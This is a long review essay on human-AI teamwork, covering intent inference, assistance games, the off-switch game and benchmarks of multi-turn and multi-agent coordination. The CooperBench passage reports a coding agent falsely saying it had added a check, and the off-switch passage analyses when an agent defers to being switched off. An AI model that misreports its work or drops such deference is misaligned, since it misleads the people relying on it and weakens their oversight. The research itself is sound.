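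Another question is whether a machine can be committed to a team. Tambe's pilots told one another before they dropped a task, without needing to feel obliged to do so. That may be all the commitment a team needs to coordinate. In a review of the committee's report, Ryan Quandt (2023) argues that such functional accounts of membership require too little. In his view, someone who follows instructions at a station, unaware of any shared goal, is not part of a team. He would require each member to be aware of its own task, aware that its teammates are aware of theirs, and so on without end. This is close to the mutual belief in Levesque and colleagues' definition, which human teams cannot guarantee either when messages can get lost.

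### A difference of kind or degree

Human teams do have asymmetries in policy and intent, so Ni and colleagues' claim that they have none is wrong if taken literally. The committee distinguishes a team from a group mainly by its members' differences and their dependence on one another. In an aircraft, for example, one person flies and another navigates. Each knows things the other does not, and their individual goals may diverge. But the gaps in skill and habit between people are usually smaller than those between a person and a program.

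The difference in habits between a person and a program is a matter of degree, but the two may lack the usual means of coping with it. Klein and colleagues cite Charles Billings and David Woods, who argue that people and machines have an "inherent asymmetry" in their ability to coordinate. A surgeon and a nurse with different habits can notice each other's hesitation, ask about it, and draw on a lifetime of dealing with people. A program has much less of this ability and experience, and the person's experience of other people may mislead them about the program.

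Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue that people relate to machine teammates in a fundamentally different way than to tools. A fighter pilot uses the autopilot much as other people use an automated lift. The same pilot, they suggest, would recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's survival can depend on either machine, but the pilot has to wonder whether the drone will help when needed. Lyons and colleagues think that this kind of cooperation draws on social instincts that people do not use with tools. In one study they cite, people complied twice as often with a planner's requests to re-route a drone when they could see the reasons. The wingman example is a prediction about how pilots would feel, though, and the feeling might fade with experience.

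Accountability is the best candidate for a difference in kind between human and artificial team members. A contractor may have less at stake in a project than a permanent employee, but still has a fee and a reputation to lose.

### When the agent's plans keep changing

In 1995, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out a theory of situation awareness that describes what a person needs to know in a changing situation at three levels: perceiving the relevant cues, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In the drone crew, the photographer might see the next target on the list, realise that the drone is too high for a clear picture, and expect the pilot to descend. Team situation awareness exists when members' perceptions, understanding and expectations are compatible enough for them to coordinate. Shared mental models help produce it, and members maintain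 it by talking, monitoring and checking.

In 2025, Lou and colleagues extended this theory to human-AI teams. They added that members need clear roles but must also be able to change them, and warned that people often struggle to state the goals they want an agent to share. In a 2026 paper, they questioned the assumption that members' awareness converges as they work together. That assumption is reasonable when the task and the teammates stay much the same, but an agent built on a large language model may revise its plan partway through a job or change how it weighs competing goals.

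Suppose someone asks an agent to organise a workshop. The agent first books a large lecture hall, then chooses a schedule and catering to fit. Each step makes sense given the last, and the person approves them all. She realises only later that the agent has been planning for a large audience, when she wanted small discussions.

Lou and colleagues describe several ways such a gap can grow. The agent may update its representation of the task faster than the person can follow, and early choices may rule out later ones. A correction can become outdated if the agent's priorities later change. Because the results still look coherent, the person may feel in control even after losing track of how the agent is making decisions.

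Agreement about the present is therefore not enough, and Lou and colleagues propose also measuring "projection congruence", the degree to which a person and an agent expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals. They recommend requiring an agent to get new permission before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to another system. Their paper is a theoretical commentary that offers questions for future experiments rather than results. Measuring projection congruence would require a readable record of what the agent expects, which many current systems do not provide.

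### Two models of mind

Hemmatian and colleagues argue that in a mixed team, the person needs a model of the machine's mind and the machine needs a model of the person's. By "mind" they mean only the cognitive operations that each side uses. People in an all-human team can apply the same everyday understanding of other people to every member. In a mixed team, that understanding is unreliable when people apply it to the machine, and the machine has to acquire its own understanding of people.

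People's model of the machine tends to go wrong because they treat a fluent program like a person and assume it has understanding and common ground that it may not have. When people talk to each other, they leave out what the listener probably knows. Instructing an AI system this way tends to get poor results, because the system usually needs explicit detail and frequent checking. The machine infers a person's goals from statistical patterns. Hemmatian and colleagues think that many apparent coordination failures are failures in one member's model of the other, and that making either member more capable would not alone fix them. Their work synthesizes other research, and many of its claims about mixed groups are untested conjectures.

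It is also unclear how detailed the machine's model has to be. The National Academies committee distinguishes a theory of mind, which attributes beliefs, desires and intentions to others, from a theory of behaviour, which interprets what they do in context. Animals seem to work with people using only a theory of behaviour. The committee says it is not yet known what a team loses when its AI member has only a theory of behaviour.

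## Why is it hard to infer a person's intent from what they do?

Most methods for inferring a partner's intent use a very simple theory of mind, in which the person has a goal and usually acts in ways that serve it. They work backwards from the person's actions to the goal. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning when the aim is to recover a reward function. How well it works depends on the assumptions about the person, which are hard to check by watching what the person does.

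### From actions to goals

Suppose a person is standing between two doors, A and B, and an agent has to work out which one they are heading for. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a goal $\theta$ after the agent has seen the actions $a_1$ to $a_n$:

$$P(\theta \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)$$

$P(\theta)$ is the prior, the probability the agent assigns to the goal before the person acts. The product is the likelihood, the probability of the person's actions in the situations $s_i$ where they occurred, if the person had that goal. The agent computes the right-hand side for each goal, then scales the results to sum to one.

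To calculate the likelihood, the agent needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s, a'; \theta))}$$

$Q(s, a; \theta)$ is the total reward a person with goal $\theta$ can expect if they take action $a$ in state $s$ and act sensibly afterwards. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) explains that a person with $\beta$ close to zero chooses at random, and that as $\beta$ grows they choose only the best actions. In between, people make mistakes that lose a little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot. Since $\beta$ multiplies $Q$, its value depends on the units of reward, so a $\beta$ measured in one task is a poor guide to its value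 in another.

In the example, let each step towards a door be better by one unit of $Q$ for someone who wants that door. If $\beta$ is 1, a person who wants A steps towards A with probability 0.731, and a person who wants B does so with probability 0.269. Each step towards A therefore multiplies the odds on A by $e^{\beta}$, or about 2.7. Starting from even odds, two steps towards A give

$$P(A \mid \text{two steps}) = \frac{e^{2\beta}}{e^{2\beta} + 1}$$

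which is 0.881 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.998 if $\beta$ is 3.

Suppose the person's $\beta$ is 1 but the agent assumes it is 3. After seeing a single step, the agent puts the chance that it is wrong at about one in 400, when it is really about one in eight. The agent should be that confident only after three steps.

### Where the inference goes wrong

Many actions fit several goals. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI coach for teams of two. In one of its test tasks, a person and a robot carry three heavy boxes to a truck. They have to lift each box together, but each can see only part of the area and they cannot talk. Someone carrying a box is almost certainly heading for the truck. Someone with empty hands could be heading for any of the boxes, and a step that is equally good for reaching all three does not change the probability of any of them. This holds for any value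 of $\beta$, which sets how reliably the person is assumed to choose better actions.

To train the coach, Seo and colleagues had 40 people play while clicking on the place they meant to go next. The resulting model simulates how a person moves towards a given destination. When the destination was the truck, the simulated person completed the task within 20 time steps in 99.6 per cent of runs, compared with 69 to 75 per cent for the boxes. These figures measure how well the model acts on an intent it has been given rather than its ability to detect one, but Seo and colleagues attribute the difference to the same ambiguity.

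A wrong model of human error does more damage, because more data can make the agent's inference worse. Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, so they should cancel out over time. But a person who wants door B and wrongly believes that the way there leads past door A will keep walking towards A. After ten steps, an agent that uses a noisy-rationality model with $\beta = 1$ gives odds of about 22,000 to one in favour of A.

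*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) studied this kind of mistake in teams of three who searched a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. Players could leave numbered markers outside rooms to tell the others what was inside. For two players, the legend said that marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "victim here". The third player's legend swapped these meanings, and nobody told the players that their legends might differ, so the same marker could mean opposite things depending on who placed it.

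The researchers' program tracked what appeared on each player's screen and which markers the player then placed. It identified the player whose legend differed from the others' significantly more often than chance, and about as accurately as human observers did. So an agent can allow for false beliefs, at least when the possible beliefs are specified in advance. The designers made this program's task much easier by specifying that there were only two legends and that exactly one player had the second.

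People also change their minds. If a person takes ten steps towards A and then decides on B, an agent that assumes a fixed goal needs to see ten steps towards B before it considers the two equally likely again. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, address this by dividing the job into subtasks. Their agent estimates how likely the person is to be doing each subtask and updates those probabilities as the person moves. When the person finishes a subtask, the agent discards the old evidence and sets new starting probabilities. It simulates where a fairly sensible person would go next from their current position, then blends the result with an even spread over the remaining subtasks, to allow for people who choose an unusual order.

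Lin and colleagues' agent then uses these probabilities to plan, so it can take on a subtask the person is probably not pursuing. But the probabilities reset only when someone completes a subtask. If the person abandons one halfway, the agent has to revise its earlier conclusion one step at a time. Seo and colleagues' model allows intent to change at any moment, though it had to learn from labelled examples how often and in what circumstances people change their intent.

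Finally, people behave differently when someone is watching or helping. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person makes two items of office stationery, and a robot watches and then makes a large batch. The robot can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two paperclips will conclude that she prefers them and make 90, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.04 on her own items so that the robot makes the batch she values more.

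Her choice is now a poor guide to what she would do alone. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it will conclude that she values the two items exactly equally. That error is harmless here. A similar error would matter more in a kitchen, for example, if someone stopped fetching dishes because they were relying on the agent to do it, and the agent concluded that they didn't want any.

### Separating goals from errors

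A better model of human error would help with much of the difficulty of inferring intent, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that people's errors and goals can't both be learned from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's policy, $p(R) = \pi$. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more observation would not help.

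Any policy at all has at least these three explanations:

- The person wants nothing, and acts this way regardless. The reward is always zero, and the planner produces the policy whatever the reward is.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is one for the action they take in each situation and zero for any other, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
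- The person wants the opposite of what they do. The reward is minus one for the action they take and zero for any other, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

The same action can fit several explanations of what a person wants. In Overcooked, for example, a person who puts an onion on the counter may want soup, may have no preferences, or may hate putting onions on counters but be very bad at avoiding it. An agent trying to help needs to know which explanation is right, because it should act differently under each. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that whatever an agent does without knowing this, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with the evidence.

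Scientists usually rule out far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. By this measure, the three odd explanations are very simple, because a program that already produces the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce any of them. A true account of someone's goals and biases would have to include details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less over wine. Whatever the true account is, reversing the sign of both the goals and the planner gives another that is almost exactly as short, in which the person wants the opposite of everything we think they want and consistently fails to get it.

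The sign reversal is the strongest part of the argument. The claim that a true account must be longer than the odd ones is weaker, as Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. The odd accounts are built from the policy, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the policy. If that program works by representing the person's real goals and ways of planning, then the true account is among the simplest. Similar reasoning would also cast doubt on physics, since "the universe began empty, and its laws list everything that happened next" fits every observation, yet few people think this makes simplicity useless for finding physical laws.

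### What assumptions and extra evidence can do

Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that inferring intent is hopeless. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about people that they did not get from observation alone. With enough data, a few such assumptions might let a machine make these judgments too.

In a small task, such as one in a kitchen or a maze, an agent that makes a few assumptions can largely ignore the impossibility proof. Noisy rationality with a positive $\beta$ assumes that people are more likely to choose what serves their goals than what harms them, which rules out the sign reversal. A short list of possible goals, such as door A and door B, rules out a person who wants nothing and a person who wants only to do whatever they do. But the first assumption is false wherever people's mistakes are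 systematic, as with the person who believes that the way to B leads past A. The list of goals also gets harder to write as tasks become more open-ended.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, show how well this can work when the assumptions hold. Their agents estimate a partner's hidden reward by comparing its behaviour with a library of examples whose rewards are known. They then use policies prepared in advance for many possible rewards, so they do not have to retrain during the task. In the hardest of a set of simulated battles, this raised the partners' reward by up to 50 per cent, and it also worked when the hidden reward changed. The partners were programs, though, and most of them had been trained to maximise a reward, so they were the kind of agent that the method assumes. People may not be. (A related approach skips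 the reward and matches the partner to one of several stored policies.)

The other remedy is to get better evidence, and the simplest way is to let people indicate what they want, either in words, which brings its own difficulties, or by pointing. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, tested pointing in a game where two players take turns moving one token through a maze. Each player sees different walls and can mark the squares where they would like the other to move the token next.

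People who played with an agent that used several marked squares had an 18.52 per cent higher success rate than those who played with an agent that followed a simple shortest-path rule. Their success rate was 5.56 per cent higher than with an otherwise similar agent limited to one marked square. The smaller figure better reflects the value of the extra marks because the shortest-path agent, unlike the other two, could not search ahead. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, agents that searched ahead reached the goal more than 99 per cent of the time even without marks, and the marks mainly saved steps.

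Seo and colleagues gathered their extra evidence beforehand, from the people who clicked on their destinations. They then ran a randomised trial with 60 new participants, half of whom had the coach. Whenever the coach inferred that the person and the robot had different plans, and that the mismatch would hurt their performance enough, it paused the game and recommended a plan. Coached teams averaged 90.8 in the box task, after a deduction for the time the interruptions took, against 78.6 for teams without the coach. In a flood-rescue task, coached teams scored 6.1 against 5.3.

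Imperfect inference can still be useful, but the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from inferring intent, because the other group had no coach. A coach that just named a box occasionally might also have helped two players who could not talk.

### Agents that know they might be wrong

An agent can also avoid some of the harm by accounting for its uncertainty when it acts, instead of relying only on its best guess. This is the idea behind assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person and the agent share a reward but only the person knows what it depends on. Because the agent gets no reward for a confident mistake, it has a reason to find out more, even if nobody programs it to be curious or cautious.

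*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows this with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the agent by the two doors gains 10 points for opening door A if the person wants A and loses 10 if they want B. If the probability that they want A is 0.881, opening it at once gains 7.62 points on average. If the agent waits and the person stops it whenever it is wrong, the average is 8.81. Waiting gains an extra 1.19 points, so the agent should wait if the delay loses fewer points than that. Asking a question or watching for another step can be worthwhile for the same reason.

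An agent that assumed a $\beta$ of 3 would put the probability at 0.998 and value waiting at only about 0.02 points. The harm from almost any delay would outweigh that, so the agent would go ahead. Overconfidence about the person thus removes the agent's reason to check with them. In this example, waiting is also worthwhile only if the person is right more often than the agent's own guess would be.

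The best strategy for an assistance game is hard to compute. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the agent needs only the current state and its probabilities for the person's goal, not a full record of the past, but the calculation still quickly becomes too large. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the person already knows the goal to reduce the calculation by an exponential factor, and they removed the assumption that the person is rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. Over many rounds, these methods guarantee about 63 per cent of the reward that the best pair of policies would have achieved, and the paper proves that no efficient method can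 guarantee a larger share.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines the best pair of policies as what the person and the robot could achieve if they agreed on their strategies before the person learned the goal. Two strangers may not reach it, because without such an agreement the person may signal the goal in a way the robot cannot interpret.

### Reading actions as messages

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how much can depend on whether a robot treats an action as a message. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs the next block beside the stack. The second needs one block beside the stack and one on top, in either order.

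Suppose that the person wants the first shape, but the robot starts out giving it a probability of only 0.2. The person puts a block beside the stack. A robot that models the person as working alone reasons that someone building the first shape would always do this, while someone building the second would do it half the time. Its probability for the first shape becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

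The robot still assigns the second shape a higher probability, so it puts a block on top and spoils the work. Having the robot assume that the person is more reliable does not help, because a perfectly rational person working alone would act the same way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. If the robot's initial probability for the shape the person wants is below one third, the person can do nothing to stop it from building the wrong one.

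Their solution is for the robot to model a person who knows the robot is watching. If such a person wanted the second shape, they would do better to put the block on top, since that could not be mistaken for the first shape. The robot can therefore take a block beside the stack as a sign that the person wants the first shape, even though putting it there would also have been a sensible way to begin the second. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to find an optimal strategy in games where both players can work out the same matching of goals to actions.

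The robot may now mistake an ordinary action for a message. If someone who wants the second shape puts a block beside the stack without thinking about the robot, the robot will misunderstand them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that their robot at least leaves the person a way to get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. This is an advantage, but the person has to find out how the robot will interpret each action.

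### A test with houses

Researchers had studied assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a transparent blueprint and an assistant helps without knowing the design. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block including air, which allows for more than $10^{400}$ designs. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

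PPO, a standard learning method, failed at this. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The researchers' own method, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. One part of a neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The assistant uses both predictions to search through possible futures before it acts. With a simulated person, it built 27 per cent of the house, compared with about 7 per cent for the best PPO assistant, and reduced the person's block placements and removals from about 200 to 158.

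The simulated person had to resemble a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models with recordings of five people building houses:

| Model of the person | Error in predicting people building alone (lower is better) | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking with some noise (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking with planning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
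| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model, which approximates noisy rationality, predicted people worst. Assistants trained with either of the reward-seeking models also did worst when paired with the other simulated people. These results are good evidence against noisy rationality as a complete account of how people build, though a noisier version might have predicted them better. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors built up and it worked too slowly. Adding planning fixed the speed with little loss of accuracy, so the researchers trained their final assistant with that model.

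The recordings also give a rough idea of how much an assistant changes people's behaviour. When predicting what people with an assistant would do, an imitation model trained only on people building alone had an error of 2.15, compared with 2.06 for a model trained on people with an assistant. The difference is small, and each model learned from only nine recordings.

In the final study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitating assistant, and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or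 two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other blocks that were wrong in the same way.

The imitating assistant had learned from few examples, so the gap between the two assistants may be due as much to the amount of training data as to assistance games. The task also removed some of the difficulty of inferring intent, because each person built from a blueprint that made their goal complete from the start and kept it fixed. People who build without a blueprint often decide what they want as they go.

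## Can language-model agents work out intent from conversation?

In the Minecraft study, the assistant had to infer what house people wanted from where they placed blocks. If people could have typed "a stone cottage with a flat roof", that phrase would have ruled out nearly all the possible designs. Words can narrow down a goal much faster than actions, but people leave out context that seems obvious to them, limits they expect any sensible helper to respect, and preferences they may not have thought about yet. The agent has to guess each missing detail or ask about it.

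### The price of a question

Suppose someone tells an agent, "Clean up the sales spreadsheet and send it to the client." They might want it to tidy the formatting, or to delete the duplicate and incomplete rows as well. If the agent only tidies the formatting but the person wanted the rows deleted too, sending a corrected version takes five minutes. If it deletes rows the person wanted to keep, resolving the mistake with the client takes an hour. Reading and answering a question from the agent takes one minute.

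Let $p$ be the probability that they want only formatting. The average cost of each option, in minutes, is

$$\text{format: } 5(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{delete: } 60p \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } 1$$

The agent should format without asking only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the person wants this, and delete without asking only if it is more than 98 per cent sure. If it is 90 per cent sure that they want the rows gone, deleting loses 6 minutes on average, formatting 4.5 and asking 1, so deleting is the worst of the three options even though it is probably what the person wants. Tambe's helicopter pilots made much the same comparison when they weighed the burden of sending a message against the harm of a mix-up.

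The one-minute figure holds only if the person knows the answer and it settles the matter. If the agent is 70 per cent sure that formatting is right, formatting at once loses 1.5 minutes on average. If only half the answers would settle the matter, asking loses 1.75 minutes on average, so the agent should format without asking. The agent can also reduce the time lost to a wrong guess. If it deletes the rows in a copy and shows the person before sending anything, a mistake might lose 5 minutes instead of 60, and 80 per cent certainty is then enough to go ahead with either choice.

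*AM-Bench* (2026) tests when agents ask clarifying questions. It gives them ambiguous, incomplete and complete versions of the same tasks, involving websites, applications and command-line tools. It estimates how much a question could have helped from the same agent's performance with complete instructions, so the estimate does not depend on how a user replies. By this measure, some questions could have helped more than others. Performance also depended on the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), and the same change of harness could help one model and hurt another.

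OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, addresses whether a model should guess what a user means or ask. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls for models to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and seek clarification as needed. These are aims, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five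 core values*.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. To test how models handle this, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split up 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, arithmetic, summarising and other tasks. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will answer three hours. When the user mentions the melting, the model has to change its answer to five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

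A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user, who had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per message. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times with each of 15 models. Scores averaged 39 per cent lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they did about 95 per cent as well as with the original wording, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

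A lower average could mean that the models had become less able or less consistent. Laban and colleagues therefore measured two things across the ten runs of each instruction:

$$A = S_{90} \qquad\qquad U = S_{90} - S_{10}$$

$S_{90}$ and $S_{10}$ are the scores at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude, $A$, measures how well a model does in a good run, and unreliability, $U$, measures the gap between a good run and a bad one. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. So the models could often do the task, but a user could not count on them to do it in any one conversation.

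The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then keep parts of that solution when new facts contradicted it. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models wrote replies about a third longer than the others, and their performance dropped just as much. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem, and splitting it into eight made little further difference.

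Laban and colleagues also tried repeating information to these two models. The scores are averages over four of the tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
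| One piece per message, then everything again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contained everything in the list, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than it did with the list alone. The earlier conversation, including the model's own mistaken answers, evidently lowered its score.

Laban and colleagues think that real conversations probably go worse than their simulations, because their simulated user always eventually provided all the necessary information and rarely strayed from the subject. But there are also reasons to expect real conversations to go better. The simulated user revealed one piece of information at a time whatever the model asked, so a model that asked five good questions at once would get only one answer. A person could answer all five, or could notice and correct a false assumption the model had made. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026)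 notes that a test that holds the user constant cannot show what users do when a model goes wrong. It also reports cases in which one party contributed to a repair but the other could not use the contribution, so people can't always rescue a conversation.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeated the comparison with five models and found that all of them, including the newer ones, did worse when the request arrived in pieces. On a scale from zero to one, the loss was 0.224 for a Qwen model, 0.211 for DeepSeek, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.164 for Grok and 0.137 for a model called Luna. Luna's loss was about 30 per cent smaller than GPT-4o's, a modest improvement. The comparison did not include a Claude or Gemini model. Models that scored higher on complete instructions did not reliably lose less.

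Letting a model look things up does not solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that retrieval improved the answers, but an average loss remained with every retrieval method it tested. This is partly because a question spread over several messages leads the search to different documents than the same question asked in one message.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions that real patients wrote. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question in a conversation and 59.0 on later ones, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These drops are weaker evidence about conversation itself, because a patient's follow-up question may be harder than the first. Laban and colleagues avoided that problem by using the same task in both conditions.

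### Partners who each know something

In a request, one side has information that the other has to get, but in many teams each member has knowledge or abilities that the other lacks. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four puzzles of this second kind, adapted from psychology experiments on how people communicate. Each pair had 30 turns. The researchers ran every puzzle 100 times, then another 50 times with extra instructions for the agents.

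| Puzzle | How the agents differ | Solved | Solved with extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract shapes | One sees a sequence of four shapes, and the other has to reproduce it unseen | 34% | 46% |
| Map | One sees the map, and the other moves without seeing it | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | Both see the grid, but one can place only crosses and the other only noughts | 73% | 80% |
| Room | Each sees the same room with different objects missing | 80% | 88% |

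People solve roughly 78 to 96 per cent of tasks like the one with abstract shapes, but the comparison is only rough because those experiments differed from this one.

GPT-4o also served as the judge, picking out 1,621 errors from the first 400 conversations. Hernandez and Wilson grouped these into six patterns:

- Visual interpretation (5.6 per cent of errors): misreading what is on the screen.
- Spatial reasoning (6.0 per cent): for example, directing a partner into an obstacle that is visible on the map.
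- Progress tracking (15.1 per cent): losing track of what the pair has already tried.
- Feedback integration (21.2 per cent): receiving a correction and not acting on it.
- Verification (34.7 per cent): failing to check the state of the task, or declaring it finished too early.
- Grounding (17.4 per cent): sending vague or repetitive messages that don't establish what the pair are talking about.

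Failure to use feedback was the error that most clearly separated failed conversations from successful ones, appearing in 78.5 per cent of the failed conversations and 21.5 per cent of the successful ones. One agent submitted a sequence of shapes, learned that two were wrong, tried another sequence and then went back to the first. Verification errors were the most common kind overall, but they appeared in more of the successful conversations than the failed ones, possibly because pairs that frequently check their work have more chances to make recoverable mistakes.

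The extra instructions addressed each pattern, for example by telling the agents never to resubmit an answer that had failed and to change strategy after two failures. Overall success rose from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent. This rise is unlikely to be due to chance, although the gain on any one puzzle could be. But Hernandez and Wilson wrote the instructions after studying failures on these same puzzles, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks. They also did not test other instructions of similar length, so some of the gain may come from a general reminder to be careful. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and its error rates are probably a poor guide to those of current models.

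### Two programmers or one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on work closer to a real job. In each of 652 tasks, two coding agents had to add different features to the same software. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. Each agent saw only its own assignment and worked in its own copy of the software, but the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features.

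Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. The pairs spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly increase the share of tasks completed. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use, so their edits did not conflict but the combined code failed when run.

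Pairs that shared a plan in their first message had conflicts 29.4 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for the others. Khatua and colleagues also read through 50 failed attempts to find the causes:

| Cause | Share of failures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent explained its work, and the other carried on as if that work did not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
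| Communication | 26% | An agent left a question unanswered or did not pass on what its partner needed |

In one commitment failure, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but it had not. This is worse than leaving the convoy without a signal, because a false report of success gives the partner a reason to stop checking the work.

The gap between one agent and two reflects working conditions as well as social skill. The single agent could read both assignments and test the combined code as it worked, while the paired agents could not see each other's code. Even two excellent programmers might do worse under these rules than one of them alone. Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, which they say usually gain from extra members, but they did not test human pairs on the same tasks.

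### Watching a partner or predicting it

Agents that cannot talk have to rely on other information about each other. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, separated three kinds of help in 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as carrying plates from the dining table to the kitchen. Two language-model agents did the work, one as a robot and the other as a "human" that could also do things like cleaning and switching on appliances. They could not send each other messages. The researchers turned each kind of help on and off, in every combination, for four models:

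- Observing: when the agents were in the same room, each could see what the other was doing.
- Sharing: when they were in the same room, each received what the other knew about where objects were.
- Predicting: before choosing its own action, each agent had to write down what it expected the other to do next.

Observing mainly reduced unnecessary rearrangements, whose share fell from 38.2 to 28.1 per cent with DeepSeek V3.2 and from 44.3 to 33.0 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Sharing mainly shortened tasks, by about a quarter for both models, and left their success rates almost unchanged. With sharing alone, the success rate of the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 60.9 to 54.3 per cent. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect this happened because new objects appeared in its records without being marked as coming from its partner.

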